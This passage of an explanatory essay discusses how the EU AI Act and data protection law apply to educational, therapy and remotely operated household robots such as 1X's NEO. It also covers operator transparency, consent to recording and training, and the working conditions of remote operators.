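These rules apply only to high-risk systems. In education, the Act's list of such systems includes AI that decides on admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses the appropriate level of education or monitors students for cheating. Evaluating learning outcomes counts even if the purpose is to steer further learning. The list probably covers a robot that assesses what a child knows and chooses the next lesson, but not one that encourages a child after ten seconds of inactivity. The food-chain tutor, which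 reacted to moves in a game, is a borderline case. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people.

Under the EU AI Act, a therapy robot can be high-risk if it is a medical device that the law requires an outside body to assess. Whether it needs that assessment depends largely on what the maker intends it to treat. The Act also classes AI that infers emotions from faces or voices as high-risk, and since February 2025 has banned it in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The EMOTE tutor estimated pupils' mood from their faces, so a company that sold such a tutor to European schools today would probably break the law. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt.

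Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any of these robots. Most high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

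A school that lets a teacher train its robot could legally become the robot's provider, with all the provider's duties. Under the Act, this is less likely if the original provider planned for the learning and described its limits when the system was assessed. Adding new actions or using the robot for another purpose could make it more likely.

### What users know and agree to

A Wizard-of-Oz study hides the operator, so a child may confide in a robot without knowing that an adult is listening. The school study involved a mild form of this concealment. Senft and colleagues report that the teacher sat beside each child during the introduction and explained anything unclear, then moved out of view and adopted "an attitude of disinterest" while supervising the robot. Parents had given informed consent for their children to take part and be filmed.

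Researchers in an approved study can justify temporarily hiding a robot's operator by explaining it afterwards. A school or clinic that uses a semi-autonomous robot every day has no comparable reason to hide the operator. Staff could tell users at the start that a person may be watching and may choose what the robot does. Some users might then talk less freely, but they would do so because they understood the situation.

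The AI Act requires providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, but it does not require anyone to reveal that a supposed AI is really a person. Data protection law partly covers this case, because an organisation that collects personal data must explain what the data is for and who will receive it.

People can agree to be watched without agreeing to be recorded, and neither implies permission to train a robot on the recording. A parent might let an operator see the child live, agree to recordings being stored for a month for audits, and refuse any use for training. A form with a single signature doesn't let the parent make these choices separately. A parent has to decide for a young child, but the robot can still stop recording if the child objects.

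The learning method affects how much data the organisation has to keep. SPARC's tutor stores only a few numbers for each decision, and the organisation can delete the video without losing them. If a parent withdraws consent, engineers can delete the decisions from the child's sessions from the robot's memory, and its next proposal will not draw on them. With a neural network, they may have to retrain the model without the child's data. Once the video is deleted, however, nobody can audit silent approvals or extract a signal that the robot missed, such as a sigh. Keeping the video for a short period, with strict limits on access, is a reasonable compromise.

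### NEO and the operator in the home

Some of these questions will soon affect ordinary households. In October 2025, the company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reports that the robot probably could not do tasks lasting more than about 30 seconds on its own. An owner can schedule a session for these tasks, in which a 1X employee sees through NEO's cameras, hears through its microphones and controls its movements.

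SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes one of the first demonstrations of the robot NEO for a journalist. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements.

Customers cannot yet judge how well the arrangement works at home. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced at the end of April that full-scale production had begun in California, but that the first robots would go to 1X staff to test at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that deliveries to private customers should begin by the end of the year. SMARTmania likewise reports that some American customers are still waiting for delivery in 2026, with other countries to follow from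 2027.

1X tells buyers that a person may operate NEO remotely, whereas a Wizard-of-Oz study hides the operator from participants. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule each session and then approve the operator's access by voice or phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's video and to let owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter.

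With these measures, the robot deals better than most research robots with the question of whether somebody is watching, but each measure has limits. The coloured light only helps visitors who know what it means. Blurring faces leaves the letters on the table visible, as SMARTmania points out, and if it hides expressions, the operator may not notice that someone is frightened. A robot that is barred from the bathroom also cannot clean it.

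The sessions give 1X training data as well as helping the owner. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of the customer, and that customers "can always opt out". Because 1X treats silence as agreement, an owner who never finds the setting contributes recordings without having made a decision. If 1X asked owners for consent before the first session, it would get less data but much better evidence that they had agreed.

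1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that buyers consent to the company's privacy policy. But the *Privacy Policy* (2025, version of 27 October) mainly concerns the website and dealings such as orders and job applications, and doesn't mention camera footage from a robot or its use for training. It says the company does not knowingly collect children's personal information through the website, whereas a robot in a family home will see children every day. 1X could publish separate terms for the robot before delivery, and would need to do so to obtain informed consent.

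Even consent doesn't protect a recording once it leaves the home. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to supply training data. SMARTmania reports that contract workers labelling the pictures in Venezuela shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The companies called this a breach of contract, but the images had already reached people who should not have seen them.

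Ynet News' *NEO* raises the question of operators' pay and working conditions, since operators do the chores and also train the machine that may replace them. The quality of oversight depends on those conditions too. An operator who has to finish one household's laundry quickly to reach the next appointment has little time to notice that someone in the room wants the robot to stop.
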